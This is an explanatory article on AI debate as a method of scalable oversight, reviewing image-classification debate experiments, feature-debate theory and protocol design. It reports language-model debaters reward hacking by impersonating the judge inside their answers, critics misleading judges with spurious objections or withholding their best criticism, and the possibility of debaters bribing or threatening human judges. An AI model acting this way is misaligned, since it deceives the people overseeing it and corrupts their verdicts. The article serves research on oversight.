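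The two debaters saw a whole image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only four or six pixels. Irving and colleagues trained it before the debates to recognise digits from randomly selected non-black pixels, and did not train it further during them. The debaters took turns revealing non-black pixels and could not lie about them. One debater defended the true digit and the other tried to make the judge choose a false one. Both planned each move by simulating 10,000 continuations of the debate.

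Without precommitment, the judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit. With precommitment, the liar had to name a digit at the start, and the judge chose only between that digit and the true one. Irving and colleagues ran a separate debate for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine succeeded. The last two columns of the table show how often the honest debater won.

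| Pixels | First to move | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Debate without precommitment | Debate with precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Honest debater | 59.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 59.4% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Mean of both orders | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | Honest debater | 48.2% | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 48.2% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Mean of both orders | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

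With four pixels and the honest debater moving first, debate without precommitment was hardly better than showing the judge random pixels. Precommitment raised the honest debater's success from 51.0 to 83.8 percent. It also reduced the gap in success between the two move orders from 17.4 percentage points to 2.9.

Naming a digit in advance helps the honest debater because a liar who hasn't named one can switch between lies. Suppose the image shows a 4. The liar can begin with a pixel that would fit either an 8 or a 9. If the honest debater then reveals a pixel that counts against the 9, the liar continues with the 8. The honest debater has to block nine lies with two or three pixels. If the liar has named the 9, the honest debater only needs pixels that distinguish a 4 from a 9. Irving and colleagues give the same explanation, that a declared answer reduces the number of arguments a debate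 has to cover. The gain may also come partly from the judge having to compare only two digits, which is easier than choosing among ten.

The lies that still succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this is because debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. If black pixels had been allowed, an honest debater could have refuted a false claim of 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would have a white one.

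In terms of the matrix game, an honest win with precommitment means that the true digit beat every rival under that order of moves, so debaters free to choose their answers would have had good reason to choose the true one. But this experiment tested the game and did not train a system to give answers. Kovařík and Carey report that Kovařík did so in 2019, using debate to train an image classifier.

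Kovařík and collaborators repeated the digit experiment on fewer images and obtained similar results. The honest debater did somewhat worse on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. The researchers then trained a classifier without showing it any true labels. The classifier proposed a digit for an image, and a debater defended that digit against an opponent who had not committed to one. The researchers adjusted the classifier towards the proposed digit only if it won the debate. The classifier ended up more accurate than the debates that had trained it, probably because some of the debates' mistakes cancelled out. In this simple setting, at least, an imperfect judge's verdicts were enough to train a system to give correct answers.

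### Chosen and assigned answers

Irving and colleagues assigned one debater to be honest and the other to lie because this made the test easy to interpret. If the honest debater beats every possible liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to play optimally would be honest. They recommend assigning sides at random in experiments with people too, since human debaters might otherwise both tell the truth out of habit.

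For real use, however, they want the debaters to choose their own answers. They see two advantages in having no debater whose job is to fool the judge. The designer doesn't have to define in advance what fooling the judge would mean, and the training doesn't explicitly teach deception. Assigning "yes" to one debater and "no" to the other loses the second advantage, because in every debate one of them has to defend a false answer and is rewarded for making the judge believe it.

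Assigned sides may also make debate look better than it is. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports the effect stated in its title. If this holds generally, a model told to defend an answer it considers false will argue less persuasively than a model that sincerely believes that answer. An experiment that assigns debaters false answers to defend would then underestimate the harm that a mistaken debater can do.

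### Who answers first, and whether both may agree

Kovařík and Carey's debaters answer simultaneously, but their model also allows one debater to see the other's answer before answering, as in the holiday debate. Irving and colleagues point out that if the person can correctly rank any two destinations, one answer from each debater is enough to find the best one. If Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob can name a better one and win, so Alice can win only by naming the best.

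The argument depends on there being a best destination. If Bali beats Alaska, Alaska beats Rome and Rome beats Bali, Bob can defeat whatever Alice chooses, and the person learns nothing about her answer from her defeat. If some answer loses to no other, Alice can safely choose it, so the result is the same whether the debaters answer at the same time or in turn.

If only two answers are allowed and the second debater must disagree with the first, the second has no choice of answer. In Lechner and colleagues' game, for example, the proposer answers "yes" or "no" and its opponent must argue for the other answer, so the opponent has to defend a falsehood whenever the proposer tells the truth.

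Irving and colleagues instead let both debaters give the same answer, so that neither has to defend a falsehood. But if they do, a zero-sum payoff that compares the two answers gives both debaters 0 whatever they say, so neither has a reason to show the judge anything useful.

A new version of the image experiment in 2026 showed this happening. The researchers divided each image into 36 cells, of which the judge saw four. The first debater named a digit, and the researchers tried three rules for the second:

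- It names no digit and only tries to lower the judge's confidence in the first debater's digit.
- It names a digit as soon as it has heard the first debater's, and may name the same one.
- It names a digit only after both debaters have revealed all their cells.

In one set of trials, the judge didn't see the debaters' answers and had to identify the digit from the cells alone. Under the second rule, the first debater named the correct digit about 89 to 94 percent of the time, but the judge was right only about 58 percent of the time, slightly less often than a judge who saw random cells. The debaters often named the same digit and then had no reason to choose informative cells. Under the third rule, the judge was right 81 to 88 percent of the time. A second debater who has not yet named a digit can try to make a rival digit look likely, so the first debater has to support its own with good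 evidence. When the judge could see the first debater's digit, it mostly learned to accept it, and the difference between the rules almost disappeared.

The third rule requires only one debater to commit to an answer in advance. The second debater can keep several lies open, as the liar could in 2018, but must name one of them at the end. Requiring the debaters to disagree instead is easy with digits but hard with free text, because someone would have to decide whether two differently worded answers mean different things.

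Unlike the 2018 experiment, the 2026 experiment also compared debate with consultancy. In one part, the judge had been trained only on random cells, and the researchers computed exactly optimal play against it. The consultant named a digit and chose the cells that best supported it. As the consultant got better at choosing cells, its digit was correct less often, and the total drop ranged from 3.1 to 22.8 points across six sets of images. Debate had no such large decline, and at full strength it beat consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 points.

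But the experiment also compared debate with the average of the judge's opinions over all possible selections of four cells, and debate never beat this average by more than about 2.9 points. In another part, the researchers trained the judge on the selections it would face. On handwritten digits, when the judge was given the proposed digit, consultancy then reached 94.4 percent and the best form of debate 94.1 percent.

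These results weaken the case that the 2018 experiment seemed to make for debate, since that experiment compared debate only with random pixels. The newer results suggest that the opponent mainly stopped the first debater from finding rare selections of cells that misled an unprepared judge, a problem that training the judge also solved. The results don't show that debate is useless for harder questions, because a few image cells leave little room for reasoning in which an opponent's reply might expose a hidden flaw.

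### "I do not know" as an answer

A debater can admit ignorance only if the rules allow "I do not know" as an answer. Irving and colleagues want to allow it, because some questions will be too hard for the debaters or would take too long to settle. Without it, the user would receive a confident answer to such a question and could not tell that it was a guess.

A debater may answer "I do not know" only if it successfully argues that its ignorance is justified. Otherwise "I do not know" would be a safe reply to every question and debate would be useless. In the holiday debate, Alice might say that nobody can choose between Bali and Alaska with confidence because they are too different. To defeat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets for the person.

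Irving and colleagues also describe a case in which the debaters can test a claim of ignorance. The question is who wins a certain game under perfect play, and the debate can last only 100 moves. Alice answers that the game takes too long to settle within that limit. The debaters then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question was answerable; otherwise, Alice has justified her answer.

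When answers are numbers, a debater can express ignorance by answering 0.5, without any special rule. In feature debate, nobody has to defend this answer, so both debaters do best to answer 0.5 to the earlier question about whether the number of 1s is odd, even though they know the truth. The user learns that the judge is uncertain and may wrongly conclude that the debaters are too.

Getting debaters to claim ignorance as often as they should is difficult, partly because claiming it too rarely is easy to miss. The debates still produce answers, and the designer may not notice that the opponent should have been able to win by pointing out that nobody could know. Claiming ignorance too often is easier to notice because the debates produce few answers.

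### Answers too long for the judge to read

Some good answers are long. Irving and colleagues give the example of a request for a 100-page summary of how effective quantitative easing (central banks buying bonds to support the economy) has been. A judge may not have time to read one such summary, let alone two.

When answers are too long for the judge to read in full, each debater can fix its whole answer at the start, and both can reveal small parts of either answer during the debate. If Bob's 100-page summary contains a serious error on page 60, Alice can show the judge that passage and explain what is wrong with it. The judge doesn't need to read the other 99 pages unless the debate leads there. Precommitment is necessary because Bob could otherwise rewrite page 60 when Alice attacked it. The system also has to guarantee that a revealed passage comes from the original answer.

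Irving and colleagues also see a safety benefit. If an answer would harm anyone who acted on it, the opponent can warn the judge while most of the answer remains hidden. They acknowledge that this works only if their broader claims about debate are true. The opponent must, for instance, be able to spot the dangerous passage.

An answer can also be a sequence of actions, such as the movements of a robot. The best action may depend on the results of earlier ones, so the debaters can't choose the whole sequence in advance. Irving and colleagues propose holding a separate debate for each action during training. The trained system could then act without debating.

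### Training debaters to make proposals

Most earlier experiments that trained language models to debate gave them two possible answers to a question about a story and told them which to defend. In 2026, researchers began to train debaters on games that open with a free-text proposal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one model, the proposer, write a full solution to a competition-style mathematics problem. Another, the critic, argued that the solution was wrong without offering an alternative. A weaker model then judged whether the proposer's final answer was correct.

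A single model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned to play both roles by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward came from the judge's verdicts, and the judge didn't change. In the comparison condition, the judge saw the proposal without criticism.

Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell, even as its rewards from the judge kept rising. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. Avoiding the later decline may matter more than the two-point gain at the peak, because a developer without correct answers to check against wouldn't know when to stop training.

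One risk of allowing free text as an answer is that a debater can impersonate the judge. In the transcripts, a proposer trained without a critic learned to write comments into its solution that posed as the judge's. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions did this. It could not have done so if its answer had to be a number or a "yes". Restricting the format of the proposal did not easily fix the problem. In two further experiments without a critic, accuracy peaked lower and declined quickly when the researchers asked for numbered steps of limited length, and showing the judge two solutions to compare also made things worse, because the judge chose between them on grounds other than correctness.

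One experiment is relevant to whether debaters should choose their answers or be assigned them. The researchers instructed the proposer to give a wrong final answer and then trained it as before. It made deliberate mistakes at first, but it learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as a proposer without it. The reward affected the proposer's behavior more than the instruction did, and correct solutions were apparently the easier way to earn it. This is a mild test, since an instruction is easier to overcome than a tendency to deceive acquired in earlier training.

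Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a similar experiment from the same year. The proposals in that experiment also became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct proposals. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the results differed partly because the models in that experiment could already solve most of the problems and had little left to learn.

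In that other experiment, when both debaters offered a solution, the two solutions were often essentially the same, so the debaters agreed or argued over trivial details. Having one debater propose a solution and the other criticize it guarantees a disagreement and turns any open question into a yes-or-no question about the proposal. But the critic can then win only by saying "no". Kenton and colleagues instructed their critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end, it rarely conceded despite its instructions.

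## What language the debaters can use

Once both debaters have answered, they argue by sending messages from the communication language, L_c. Kovařík and Carey let this language be any set, so it may contain English sentences, feature numbers or pixel positions. The argumentation protocol, P, determines which of these messages a debater may send next. In chess, the language would be every move a player can write down, and the protocol would determine which moves are legal in the current position.

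### Where the language ends and the protocol begins

Distinguishing the language from the protocol is useful when the judge changes. In Kovařík and Carey's model, a different judge can mean a different protocol, but the language stays the same. A restriction therefore belongs to the language if it applies to each message regardless of what the debaters have said before, and if applying it requires no discretion. A designer could do without the distinction by putting every possible string of characters into the language and having the protocol rule out the unwanted ones on every turn.

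By this test, a limit of 200 characters per message belongs to the language, which then contains only strings of up to 200 characters. A limit of 2,000 characters for the whole debate belongs to the protocol, because whether a debater may send a 150-character message depends on how many characters it has already used.

A ban on jargon can be part of the language or part of the protocol. If the software rejects every word outside a list of 3,000 common ones, the ban is part of the language. A rule against terms that the judge doesn't know belongs to the protocol, because it depends on who is judging. "Torque" would be acceptable with an engineer as judge, but perhaps not with a historian. The word list is easier to enforce, but it allows common words with technical meanings, such as "significant" or "normal", and blocks rare words that the debater has just explained.

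Kovařík and Carey give the example of a channel that can physically carry only 0s and 1s. They write this language as {0, 1}*, which means all finite strings of 0s and 1s. This restricts the debaters less than it seems to, because they could spell out any English sentence using eight digits per character, and a judge with a decoder could read it. To limit what the debaters can express, the designer also has to limit the length of the strings or fix what each string means.

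In feature debate, each message is a feature's number, and under the rules, sending "7" reveals the true value of feature 7. A number is enough only because Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters never lie about features. If debaters could lie, each message would also have to include a claimed value.

### From pixels to prose

The table compares some languages that researchers have used or proposed, roughly from the narrowest to the richest.

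| Language | What a debater can lie about | What the judge has to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels of a hidden image | Nothing, though the selection may mislead | What a few scattered pixels suggest about the whole image |
| Feature numbers | Nothing, with the same reservation | How each value changes the probability of an answer |
| Single bits of a feature | Nothing, with the same reservation | A range of possible values that halves with each bit |
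| Rectangles on a blank image | What is inside the rectangle, if the debater also describes it | Where in the image the debater is pointing |
| Checked quotations from a hidden text | What the passage means and what surrounds it, but not its wording | A short passage without its context |
| Free prose | Anything | Any argument the debater chooses to make |

OpenAI described each revealed pixel in the digit experiment as a stand-in for a point in a discussion. Unlike such a point, a revealed pixel cannot be false, so pixel games test how well a judge copes with misleading selections of true evidence, but not with ordinary lying. The choice of evidence also matters beyond its effect on the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even accurate transcripts that lead to correct verdicts can disclose unwanted information.

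In free prose, debaters can make false claims about material the judge cannot see. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. They conclude that when debaters show the judge part of some hidden material, that part must be genuine. A prose debate about hidden material therefore needs at least one kind of message that cannot be false.

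Checked quotations serve this purpose in the experiments with hidden stories, but they can still mislead. If a will reads "I leave the house to my brother, unless he has moved abroad", a debater can accurately quote the first seven words and leave out the condition, which the opponent then has to quote.

One of these experiments was *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Its judges answered questions about short stories more accurately after hearing two language models debate than after hearing a single consultant or getting no help, according to Fleming's *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*. Fleming reports replicating these results with little computing power and models not optimised for persuasiveness. The models are now old, and comparing debate with consultancy does not show how much of the benefit came from the checked quotations.

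### Arguments that reveal one bit

Kovařík and Carey also analyse a language for arguments that convey only part of a fact, as when someone learns which city a person lives in but not the address. They write each feature in binary, so that 0.75 becomes 0.11, and let each argument reveal one bit (binary digit) of one feature. From a feature's first bit, the judge learns whether its value lies in the lower or upper half of the range from 0 to 1, and each further bit halves the remaining range. The debaters must reveal a feature's bits in order. This is a rule of the protocol, because which bit a debater may reveal next depends on the bits already revealed.

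Suppose feature 1 has the value 0.6 and feature 2 has the value 0.25. The first bit of feature 1 is 1, so the judge learns that its value is between 0.5 and 1. Its second bit is 0, which narrows the range to between 0.5 and 0.75. The first bit of feature 2 is 0, so its value is between 0 and 0.5.

Kovařík and Carey's Proposition 13 limits the debate error for questions in which later features matter less and less. For example, an insurer might ask what fraction of a building's value a flood has destroyed. Feature 1 is the fraction of the foundations destroyed and makes up half of the answer. Feature 2, for the walls, makes up a quarter, feature 3, for the roof, an eighth, and so on. The general condition is that for any two worlds w and w′,

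|f(w) − f(w′)| ≤ L · (|w₁ − w′₁|/2 + |w₂ − w′₂|/4 + |w₃ − w′₃|/8 + …)

where L is a constant that depends on the question. In the flood example, L = 1.

A debater can keep the error small by naming features in the order 1, then 1 and 2, then 1, 2 and 3, and so on. After n such passes, it has made N = n(n+1)/2 arguments, which takes N rounds. It has revealed n bits of feature 1, n − 1 bits of feature 2, and so on down to one bit of feature n. What the judge still doesn't know about feature 1 can change the answer by at most L/2 × 1/2ⁿ, or L/2ⁿ⁺¹. The limit is the same for each of the other features up to n, because each one matters half as much as the one before it but has one bit fewer revealed. All the features after n can together change the answer by at most L/2ⁿ. The total is

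n × L/2ⁿ⁺¹ + L/2ⁿ = L(n+2)/2ⁿ⁺¹

In every world the judge still considers possible, the answer lies within this distance of the truth, so the judge's average over those worlds does too. The opponent can't prevent this, because any bits it reveals only rule out more worlds. Since either debater can follow this strategy, both ends of the interval of optimal answers lie within the same distance of the truth. The debate error is therefore at most this distance, by Lemma 8.

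The preprint of Kovařík and Carey's paper states the final result in a simpler form, L/2^⌊√N⌋, where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. The two formulas don't always agree:

| Passes, n | Rounds, N | L(n+2)/2ⁿ⁺¹ | L/2^⌊√N⌋ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.5L | 0.5L |
| 3 | 6 | 0.3125L | 0.25L |
| 4 | 10 | 0.1875L | 0.125L |
| 6 | 21 | 0.0625L | 0.0625L |
| 11 | 66 | 0.0032L | 0.0039L |

The last step of the preprint's proof uses the bound 2n/2ⁿ⁺¹ ≤ 1/2ⁿ, but the left side equals n/2ⁿ, so the proof is missing a factor of n.

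The flood example shows that the simpler formula is too optimistic for ten rounds. Suppose the building is undamaged, so every bit is 0, but the judge expects each bit to be 1 with probability 0.99. The truthful debater reveals the ten bits that matter most. Its opponent argues about features so far down the list that they hardly affect the answer. The judge concludes that the flood destroyed about 0.99 × 0.1875, or 0.186, of the building's value. Optimal debaters give that answer, so the error is well above 0.125. The mistake matters little for long debates, because from 66 rounds onwards the simpler formula is no smaller than the one derived above.

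A narrow language makes the debate less accurate. If each argument revealed a whole feature, one debater could reveal the first ten features in ten rounds, and the error would be at most L/1,024. When each argument reveals only a single bit, the error can be close to 0.1875L. The debate still gives an approximate answer long before the judge knows everything.

The condition on the question is demanding, though. If the tenth feature alone can change the answer from 0 to 1, L must be at least 1,024, and the limit on the debate error doesn't fall below 1 until the debate has lasted 91 rounds. Kovařík and Carey's main point is that a known limit on the weight of the arguments gives a limit on the debate error, and they attach no special importance to weights that halve each time.

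### The cat-or-dog game

Irving and colleagues designed a game that combines a rich language with a very narrow one. Two debaters see a photograph of either a cat or a dog. The judge cannot see the photograph. The debaters can say anything about it and draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each debater can also reveal one pixel per debate and cannot lie about that pixel. Irving and colleagues suggest that people could play a similar game with a hidden Wikipedia page, from which the debaters may reveal one word.

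In their example, Alice truthfully says that the picture shows a cat, and Bob says it shows a dog. Alice draws a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't accept this, so he says the dog is playing in grass and the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice draws a thin rectangle and replies that if the spot were grass, there would be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob needs another explanation that fits what he has already said. Eventually they disagree about a particular pixel and Bob runs out of plausible explanations. Alice reveals the pixel and wins.

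The limit of one pixel still lets Alice describe the colours of as many pixels as she likes. If she lies about one of them, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so he effectively admits that her description is true if he doesn't reveal one. A single pixel can therefore support a long series of claims about colour, provided that Bob knows the true colours and the judge understands that not revealing a pixel counts as an admission.

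High-level claims also save time. If the contract in the earlier example had 300 clauses, a debater restricted to revealing features would need 300 arguments to prove them all harmless. In free prose, the debater can claim that all 300 are harmless. If the opponent disagrees, it has to name a clause it considers harmful, and the judge only needs to read that one. This depends on the opponent looking for harmful clauses and being able to recognise them.

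Kovařík and Carey consider such claims critical to the success of debate, partly because a claim commits the debater who makes it. Their feature debate model leaves these claims out, but they consider adding them especially promising. One way to do so would be to describe the world as a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked facts in which the probability of each fact depends on others. The facts could include "this patch is a dog's ear" and the colour of a pixel in the patch, and debaters would make claims about them. Kovařík and Carey expect this language to be easier to analyse than prose but not necessarily useful in practice, because such networks are hard to obtain and take a lot of computing power.

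The evidence from the cat-or-dog game is slight, because Irving and colleagues played it only informally, on a website they built for it, and give no win rates. They report that lying was extremely difficult when the players knew how to play and that the honest player usually won, but they leave formal experiments to later work. They also acknowledge that someone could believe debate works for cats and dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. There may be no fact that settles a moral dispute as simply as a pixel can settle a dispute about a photograph.

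### Finding good arguments among many sentences

A richer language makes it harder for debaters to find good strategies. In the digit experiment, an image had 784 pixels and the longer debates revealed six, so there were fewer than 784⁶ (about 2 × 10¹⁷) possible debates about each image. That is too many to examine one by one, but simulating 10,000 continuations per move was enough for the honest debater to win most of the time.

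*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* puts the number of possible messages in a debate held in language at 2ⁿ for a message of n bits, where n can be in the hundreds or thousands. Elad Hazan, one of its authors, suggests in his talk *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization* that the debate game has perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. At eight bits per character, that is the number of possible messages of only 125 characters. No computer could list them all, and the standard methods for learning to play such games need more computing time as the number of moves grows.

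These methods measure a player's performance by its regret, which is how much more reward it would have earned over many games by always playing the single best move. If both players' average regret falls towards zero, their joint play approaches a form of equilibrium. *Playing Large Games* avoids listing every move by using oracles, which find the best reply to everything the opponent has played so far.

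An oracle that only finds the best reply to the past is not enough in general, because it makes the player predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knew that a player always did this could predict and beat every move. Adding random noise to the scores of the possible moves before choosing one fixes this. With M possible moves, the player's total regret over T games then grows no faster than √(T ln M), apart from a constant factor.

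For M = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, ln M is about 693. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average regret per game, ignoring the constant, is at most about 0.26 after 10,000 games and 0.08 after 100,000. Doubling the length of the messages squares M but only doubles ln M, so the player needs about twice as many games to reach the same average regret.

In this theory, a large language is not a problem in itself, as long as something can search it well. The theory counts each use of the oracle as a single step, however difficult the search, and assumes that the oracle finds the best reply. But a language model asked for the strongest objection to an argument may miss it.

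### Short messages as a protection against manipulation

Kovařík and Carey warn that a debater might find the equivalent of a software bug in a human judge, or resort to bribery or threats. The debater doesn't have to be able to carry out its promises or threats, as long as the judge believes it can. This is a reason to prefer a narrow language, since a debater that can only point to pixels can't easily offer a bribe.

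A character limit gives much weaker protection. A strict limit could allow a bribe such as "Vote for me and I will pay you", which takes 30 characters, but rule out an honest explanation of why a program fails, which may take several hundred. Even a narrow language doesn't prevent every kind of manipulation. In the 2026 image experiment, consultants misled an unprepared judge just by choosing which cells to reveal.

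Requiring short messages may limit what debaters can argue less than it seems to. Irving and colleagues argue that long arguments are usually long because they cover many separate points, whereas a debate only has to follow the point that the debaters dispute most. This reasoning works less well when a conclusion rests on several pieces of weak evidence, because refuting one of them may leave the conclusion intact. For such cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. A designer could require every message to contain a claim and a percentage showing the debater's confidence in it. Irving and colleagues caution that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, so this rule would need testing.

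There is little direct evidence on whether short messages protect a judge. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues limited the length of a proposer's steps, the proposer became less accurate. But it had no critic, and the limit applied to its solution, so the result is little evidence about the effect of limiting arguments in a debate.

Restricting the form of messages looks more promising than restricting their length alone. When the question is whether a program is correct, for example, the designer could allow the critic to send only an input and the output that the program should produce. In the tree-building problem described earlier, the critic could have sent n = 3 and s = 3 with the output "impossible". This language leaves almost no room for threats or flattery, and a computer can run the program on the input. The judge would still have to check that the critic's output is correct, and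 the critic could not explain why it is. The language also works only for claims that a single example can refute, so it would help little in a debate about where to go on vacation.

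## What a debater may say next

Kovařík and Carey define the argumentation protocol, P, as a function that takes the question, the two answers and the arguments so far and returns the set of messages allowed next. After k arguments, the next one must come from the set

P(q, a₁, a₂, x₁, …, xₖ)

Feature debate has about the simplest protocol possible, "anything not yet said". Each message there is the number of a feature, so the rule is

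P(q, a₁, a₂, i₁, …, iₖ) = {1, 2, 3, …} \ {i₁, …, iₖ}

where the backslash means "except". If the debaters have revealed features 7 and 3, the next debater may reveal any feature but those two.

This rule is the same for every question, answer and turn, but a protocol's rules can depend on all three. Debater 1 makes the odd-numbered arguments and debater 2 the even-numbered ones, so a rule that depends on the turn number can give them different jobs. For example, one debater may only propose and defend a solution, and the other may only criticise it.

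### What the last word is worth

Kovařík and Carey's debaters alternate, so one of them always speaks last. Corollary 11 of their paper gives the exact advantage of speaking last in feature debate. In the earlier corridor lamp example, with both switches up, the judge's final belief that the lamp is on is 0.18 if the debater trying to lower that belief speaks last, and 0.90 if the debater trying to raise it does.

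Suppose the debaters answer 0.3 and 0.8, which both lie between those two beliefs. If the debater who answered 0.8 speaks last, the belief ends at 0.90 and that debater earns

|0.90 − 0.3| − |0.90 − 0.8| = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5

If the debater who answered 0.3 speaks last, the belief ends at 0.18 and that debater earns

|0.18 − 0.8| − |0.18 − 0.3| = 0.62 − 0.12 = 0.5

Either way, the last speaker gains |a₁ − a₂|, the distance between the two answers, because it can push the belief past its own answer, to the side away from its opponent's. The opponent's answer is then further from the belief than the last speaker's by exactly that distance.

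The preprint derives the corollary from a more general formula, which is wrong for some answers outside the interval. For example, when a truthful debater answers 0 and speaks last against a rival that answers 0.5, the formula gives 0.32, but the payoff rule gives 0.14. The corollary still holds because it concerns only answers inside the interval.

A designer can run the same debate in both orders and treat a last-mover advantage as a warning sign, but comparing only the payoffs can miss it. By the corollary, if both debaters answer 0.5, reversing the order changes neither payoff, even though the judge's belief still ends at 0.18 in one order and 0.90 in the other. The designer should therefore also compare the judge's final beliefs, and make sure the debaters defend answers that are far apart.

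If each switch is up with probability 0.01 instead of 0.1, the two final beliefs are about 0.02 and 0.99, so whoever speaks last wins nearly everything. With human judges, the advantage may also go to the first speaker, who Kovařík and Carey note may benefit from framing the issue.

### Making the order fair

Irving and colleagues suggest three remedies in case speaking first or second gives one debater an advantage. The debaters can speak simultaneously, they can hold two debates and swap roles for the second, or the disadvantaged debater can receive compensation points. The last idea comes from Go, where the second player gets 6.5 extra points. Feature debate uses a fourth remedy, choosing the order at random.

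The lamp example illustrates the effect of each remedy. Both switches are up, so the lamp is off. One debater has answered "on" (1) and the other "off" (0), and each makes one argument. Each margin below is the winner's payoff.

| Turn order | Judge's final belief that the lamp is on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating, "off" speaks last | 0.18 | "Off" wins by 0.64 |
| Alternating, "on" speaks last | 0.90 | "On" wins by 0.80 |
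| Random | 0.18 or 0.90, equally often | Each wins half the time |
| Two debates with roles swapped | 0.18 in one, 0.90 in the other | "On" wins by 0.16 in total |
| Alternating, with 0.72 points moved from the last speaker to the first | 0.18 or 0.90 | "On" wins by 0.08 in either order |
| Simultaneous | 0, 0.18 or 0.90 | "Off" wins about 34 percent of the time |

The 0.72 points are the average of the last speaker's two winning margins. They make the verdict the same in both speaking orders, but that verdict is wrong. Holding two debates with the roles swapped also produces the wrong verdict. The judge needs to see both switches, but a fair speaking order doesn't give either debater a second argument.

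Simultaneous speech makes the debate harder to play. A debater that always revealed the same switch would be predictable, so optimal debaters choose at random. Each reveals a switch with probability 8/13, picking either switch equally often, and otherwise passes. "Off" wins if the debaters reveal different switches or both pass. Irving and colleagues warn more generally that simultaneous debates may be noisier or harder to learn.

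The other remedies also have drawbacks. Two debates give the judge twice as much to read. Compensation points require a judge who scores by degrees, and Irving and colleagues don't know how best to ask people for such scores. Random order is easy to set up and makes the game fair on average, but if a user sees only one debate, its result may depend on which order was drawn.

### Training with simultaneous speeches

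*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used simultaneous turns. Two copies of a model wrote opening speeches without seeing each other's, then each wrote a second speech after reading both openings. The judge could see only checked quotations from the stories they argued about.

The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, first on transcripts of earlier debates and then by self-play. In self-play, the model wrote alternative speeches for the same side and learned to favour those that left the judge more confident in that side. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts. Before that training, it agreed with an unopposed consultant 72 percent of the time, although consultants were right only half the time.

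Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶), without using the correct answers as a training signal. Training consultants to be more persuasive brought no such improvement. The researchers described this as the first demonstration that training language models to win debates can make a judge more accurate.

Part of the benefit of debate over consultancy came from showing the judge two sides. When the judge saw speeches from two consultants who had never read each other's arguments, most of the gap in accuracy between debate and ordinary consultancy disappeared. The study didn't compare simultaneous with alternating speeches, so a designer can't use it to choose between them.

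### Saving the best argument for last

When debaters speak simultaneously, neither can answer the other's final speech, so both still have a reason to save their strongest point for it. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), an essay by a former competitive debater, reports that critics trained by self-play learned to withhold their most valuable criticism until the final turn. The research came from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, but the essay's account is second-hand and gives no figures.

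The essay recommends a rule from American policy debate, a competitive format for school and university teams. Each speaker gives a long opening speech and later a shorter rebuttal. Rebuttals may continue earlier arguments but may not introduce new ones, which judges know to ignore. The speaking order also changes halfway, so the team that has to prove its case speaks both first and last.

In a comment on the essay, Ethan Elasky, who works on AI debate, proposes a version for AI debaters. Each side sets out its full case in its first speech, and any later argument must respond directly to something new. A critic then can't wait until its last speech to point out an error it could have raised at the start. The judge would have to enforce this, since software can't easily tell a new argument from a reply.

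Elasky nevertheless doubts that AI researchers should copy human formats much further. A rule that debaters must present their whole case at the start limits debate to questions whose full arguments are short. David Africa, another former competitor, adds that special roles and rules may weaken the benefits of self-play and make the game harder to analyse.

Human policy debaters have a fixed time for each speech, so many of them read at about 300 words a minute to fit in more arguments. A word limit might similarly lead AI debaters to write in a compressed style that people can't follow.

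### Rules about content

A protocol can also restrict the content of messages. The simplest such rule bans repetition. Software can block an identical message, but it takes a judge to recognise the same point in new words. The ban mainly saves time by stopping a debater from filling the debate with copies of one argument.

A relevance rule can succeed where every change to the turn order failed, because it can stop debaters from passing. Suppose the protocol for the lamp requires every argument to reveal a switch not yet revealed. The first speaker then has to reveal one switch and the second speaker the other. The judge's belief falls to 0 in either order, and "off" wins.

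The same rule would help the seller of the contract with three harmless clauses. Two rounds allow four arguments, so the debaters would have to reveal all three clauses between them. But to apply the rule, someone has to know which facts matter to the question, and a judge who needs a debate may not. The debate also has to be long enough to include all those facts. A weaker rule, that each message must respond to the opponent's last point, is more practical for debates in prose. For example, if Alice says that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, Bob can't reply that Bali has nicer beaches.

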